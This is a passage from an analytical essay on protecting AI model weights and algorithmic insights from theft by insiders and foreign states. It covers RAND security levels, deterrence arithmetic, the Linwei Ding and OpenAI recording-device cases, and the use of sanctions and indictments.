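In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They find 44 ways to steal these insights and again propose five levels of protection. A company can let people use a model through an interface without giving them the weights, but an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight.

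The lower two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification and controls on insiders. At the top two levels, which are meant to protect against highly capable states, a company could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of this might take years and require government help.

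Data services first required researchers to work in supervised rooms, then let them work elsewhere as trust grew. These security levels instead move back towards physical supervision as the attacker gets stronger. Vetting also gets stricter, so RAND's researchers evidently treat it as an addition to an isolated building and would not accept it as a replacement.

The framework describes what a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether that protection is worthwhile. Like the earlier report, it rests on judgement, because no public experiment has compared attacks on similar laboratories with and without isolated facilities.

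### Whom a penalty reaches

A state can get at an accredited researcher's access in at least four ways, and the threat of prison affects each of them differently.

| What happens | Who decides on the theft | What they stand to lose | Can a court reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sells access | She and the recruiter | She risks her career and prison; the recruiter risks the money | Her, unless she leaves; the recruiter, rarely |
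| Someone coerces her | The recruiter | Little, while she faces harm whatever she does | Her, but seldom the recruiter |
| Someone deceives her | The recruiter | Little | Only the recruiter, if she broke no law |
| Someone steals her login | The thief | Little, if the thief stays abroad | Rarely |

Penalties work best as a deterrent to the researcher who would sell what she can access, because she makes a choice, knows that it is wrong and has something to lose. But some people with a lot to lose still sell. Peter Williams, who had run a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling its hacking tools to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, having stolen them over about three years. He had presumably passed much stricter vetting than any data service applies, and he can hardly have thought the sale was legal.

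A coerced researcher weighs the penalty against the threat. Suppose she would pay £500,000 to avoid the harm a recruiter threatens, and expects a 5% chance of a punishment that would cost her £1 million. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.) Complying has an expected cost of £50,000, so she complies. The authorities could make her refuse by raising the chance of punishment above 50%, but she would then suffer the threatened harm instead. Making the threat easy to report would be kinder and probably more effective. An amnesty for small breaches would make her more willing to come forward, provided she believes the authorities can protect her. They may be unable to do so if her parents live in the country threatening her.

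Penalties cannot deter a researcher who doesn't know she is helping a theft. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. He later asked the engineer for technical files. By then the FBI was involved, and Xu travelled to Belgium in 2018 for what he thought was a meeting with the engineer. Belgian police arrested him and sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

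Xu's case is the best example of a court punishing someone on the sponsoring state's side, but it was possible only because he left China. The United States released him before his sentence ended, in November 2024, around the time that China freed several Americans. He had spent less than seven years in custody. A convicted academic cannot expect a government to bargain for their release as it can for its own officers.

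With a stolen login, the law threatens someone who took no part, and a thief abroad can ignore her punishment.

### The sponsor's calculation

In all four cases, somebody other than the accredited person may gain most from the theft. A sponsor goes ahead if

*q* × *V* > *B* + *C*

where *q* is the chance that the theft succeeds, *V* is what the weights are worth to the sponsor, *B* is the payment to the recruit and *C* is every other cost, including any diplomatic trouble. The recruit's prison sentence does not appear as a cost to the sponsor. It matters only through *B*, because a recruit who cares only about money will want more than the expected cost of punishment, *p* × *S*.

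The best argument for heavy penalties is that they raise the price of recruiting a researcher to steal the weights. Suppose that punishment would cost her £4 million, counting prison and the damage to her career, and that she thinks she has a 25% chance of being punished. She will then want more than £1 million. If a criminal group could sell the weights for £1.5 million and the theft has a 50% chance of success, the group expects to receive only £750,000, so the penalty deters it.

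A government might value the same weights at £100 million. Its expected gain is £50 million, so it would readily pay the researcher just over £1 million. The payment would become too expensive for the government only if the researcher's expected cost of punishment reached £50 million. At a 25% chance of punishment, that means a penalty of £200 million, which is more than any researcher has to lose. The top attackers in RAND's classification resemble those in Thiergart and colleagues' plans, with budgets of up to $1 billion, so the gap between the penalty needed and what a researcher can lose may be even wider.

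Preventing the theft works better than punishing it afterwards, because prevention lowers *q*. If the company's limits on outgoing data cut the chance of success to under 1%, the government's expected gain falls below £1 million, and even the modest bribe is no longer worth paying. Arresting the researcher a year later doesn't lower *q*, because the sponsor already has the file and loses only an agent who may have been of no further use.

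This model also has limits. Some recruits work out of loyalty or resentment and ask for little money, so for them the penalty sets no minimum price. Sponsors also care about getting caught, because they can lose an intelligence network or a trade agreement. RAND points out that a state that maintains hackers and recruiters anyway can attempt one more theft at little extra cost. This makes *C* smaller than the cost of setting up an operation from nothing.

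### One person in a thousand

Accreditation can make each person very unlikely to help a thief and still leave a large group with a weak member. The calculation used earlier for oaths applies here too. With an independent chance *c* of compromise for each person, the chance of at least one among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative *c* of 0.1%. Nobody knows the true figure for accredited researchers.

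| People with access | Comparable group | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | METR's team at Anthropic | 0.6% |
| 100 | A small outside research programme | 10% |
| 1,900 | ONS's active accredited researchers | 85% |
| 6,400 | Everyone accredited under the British scheme | 99.8% |

A survey data service that checks material before it leaves could probably accept the 85% chance. An AI company that wanted to keep the chance below 1% could give access to no more than ten such people.

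The independence assumption is generous to the recruiter in one respect and unfair in another. A recruiter will look for someone weaker than average, but every approach carries a risk, because the researcher may report it. Suppose each person approached accepts with probability *a*, reports with probability *r*, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. If a single report ends the operation, the chance that someone accepts first is

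*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

If each person approached has a 1% chance of accepting and a 20% chance of reporting it, the recruiter succeeds before being reported about 5% of the time. Training that raised the chance of a report to 50% would cut this to 2%. But if the recruiter finds people in debt who are as likely to accept as to report, the recruiter succeeds half the time. Selection and training can therefore help against a state as well, mainly by removing easy targets and making everyone else more likely to report an approach. Safe Researcher Training concentrates on handling data, and a course for people near model weights would need to spend more time on what a recruiter's approach looks like.

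### Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI technology involves an employee rather than an accredited outsider, and as far as the charges show, he took no model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, which reproduces a Justice Department announcement, puts the total at more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models.

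While doing this, Ding was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company and setting up another. According to the original indictment, a Google investigator first interviewed him in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. He was indicted in March 2024. If he had been copying model weights and sending them abroad, an interview 18 months later would have come far too late. Google's limits on outgoing data might have caught a file as large as model weights sooner, but the thousand documents he uploaded were small.

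Google's control of access to its own building also failed. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' allegation that an intern repeatedly used Ding's identity card while Ding was in China, to make it look as though Ding was at work. Anyone who borrows an identity card can use it, as with a password. A supervisor who knew Ding might have noticed that he was absent.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department said the thefts were for the benefit of China (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that his conduct would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing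 AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

The timing seems to have mattered. Mint quotes the judge as asking what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023. A careful recruiter could exploit this by letting a researcher deal only with a private company until the copying is over. The researcher would then face the lighter offence, and the government behind the company might never appear in the case.

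On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500. Sentencing guidelines had suggested zero to six months in prison, which the judge thought too low for a systematic theft. He rejected a request for home confinement partly because it would not deter others.

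Ding's prison term is about a tenth of the ten-year maximum for one trade secret count. An engineer who put his chance of conviction at 50% would expect five years in prison on average if he had read only the statute, but might expect six months if he had also read about Ding. The guidelines tie sentences for this kind of crime largely to financial loss, so the low range suggests that prosecutors had trouble proving a loss. Stealing model weights might therefore lead to a much longer sentence. The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer who received 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, which is longer than Ding's term but still far below the maximum.

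Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports the defence's argument that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The argument is fair as to how much harm he caused. It also weakens the case as evidence of theft by a state, since the court found no proof that he meant to help a state. The case still shows how long an insider with ordinary access can copy secrets from a company with excellent security engineers. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

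### A recording device at OpenAI

The second case is still only an allegation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that it had been there about two days. On several dates, cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national who joined in July 2025, near the room, which he was not authorized to use. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October.

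Prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty.

In October, prosecutors argued against bail for the arrested OpenAI engineer, citing a foreign connection as a reason he might flee. Their filing, as described in Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026), alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative, and referred to "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government". Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) cites CNBC's reading that prosecutors did not say in the filing whether the royal directed him to record or steal anything. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody as a flight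 risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

Prosecutors then told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a hearing on 24 November, Tse said "there is no spy story" in the case at present and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, prosecutors said at the same hearing that they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Possessing company documents does not prove theft, particularly when the person is an engineering lead, and his lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to turn out to be unfounded. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

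Alfozan's base salary was $385,000, and he also had substantial equity. He had previously worked at Meta (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*), so two leading AI companies had presumably checked his background. If the allegation is true, neither vetting nor the prospect of losing a well-paid job stopped him. If it is false, the case is not evidence of whether either one prevents theft.

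Whoever planted the recorder, OpenAI found it by controlling its premises. Staff discovered the device, and camera footage pointed to a suspect. The device was in the room for two days, far less than Google's 18-month delay, but the true delay was longer if some of the 540 recordings prove to be unauthorised recordings of earlier meetings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the suspect had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone could hardly capture weights, but it is well suited to capturing the spoken insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about.

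### Sanctions on the buyer

Convicting a researcher does not punish the buyer, so governments have also turned to sanctions. Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit are overseas, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property for the first time. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the targets as Sergey Zelenyuk, his Russian company, which trades as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Williams had sold the hacking tools to Operation Zero, which acted as a broker. The State Department has since also sanctioned Ding's business network, MLex reports.

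Sanctions add to *C* in the sponsor's calculation. They can hurt a broker that needs foreign banks or customers. They matter less to an intelligence agency, which has no business to lose, and they do not recover what it has bought. An AI company that receives stolen weights is probably the most vulnerable to sanctions, because it may want to sell abroad or buy American chips.

### Indicting foreign state hackers

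The United States also charges foreign officials whom it has little hope of arresting. In 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them is known to have stood trial. Later indictments have often come with other measures. Northeast Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* describes charges against seven people that were announced with sanctions, matching measures by Britain, and a reward for information. The reward suggests that the authorities did not expect to arrest them soon.

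The evidence on whether indictments change conduct is mixed. FireEye, a security company, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that successful break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen markedly since mid-2014, soon after the five officers were indicted. But the fall coincided with a reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of hacking groups and, in September 2015, an agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi against commercial cyber-theft, and FireEye credited a combination of causes. It could count only the attacks it detected, so some of the decline may reflect hackers becoming more careful.

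Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams, two American legal scholars, were much more pessimistic in a 2018 essay on the failure of the indictment strategy. They argued that Chinese theft had continued on a large scale despite years of charges. The phishing of AI policy specialists since 2025, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to a China-aligned group, at least shows that indictments have not ended such attacks. It is harder to know how many there would have been without indictments, because there is no comparable group of states that did not face the threat of them.

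If indictments did contribute to the fall after 2014, they probably did so by influencing governments. Losing the ability to holiday in Europe is a minor penalty for an officer, but the threat of sanctions before a summit gives a president a reason to order restraint. This kind of deterrence depends on diplomacy, so a data service or an AI company cannot write it into a researcher's undertaking.

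### What penalties still contribute

Criminal penalties help investigators even when they do not deter theft. A company can search its own logs and laptops, but it cannot search an employee's home or compel a foreign bank to open its records. If the conduct is a crime, the police can seek warrants. At the November hearing, investigators' evidence from Alfozan's computer and recording device showed much more than OpenAI could have learned from the encrypted recorder alone. A suspect facing a long sentence may also cooperate and might identify an undetected recruiter.

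Criminal penalties can also make vetting easier to justify, because they show that a legislature considers misuse of the material a serious crime. Questions about a visiting academic's debts, relatives and foreign travel are intrusive, and many good researchers will resent them. The questions may also protect an academic from a recruiter by giving her a chance to disclose a problem before someone else exploits it. However, a scheme focused on foreign ties could exclude honest researchers because of where they were born, and discourage those who remain from reporting a recruiter's approach.

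Convictions show that companies and police can catch insiders, but not what share they catch. Ding uploaded files to an account at the company he was stealing from, and the OpenAI recorder was behind a television. An insider who avoided such mistakes might never appear in a court record. RAND reports that most operations by the most persistent hacking groups go undiscovered for years. An AI company can better estimate its own detection rate by hiring people to attempt thefts and counting how many its guards, employees and monitoring systems detect.
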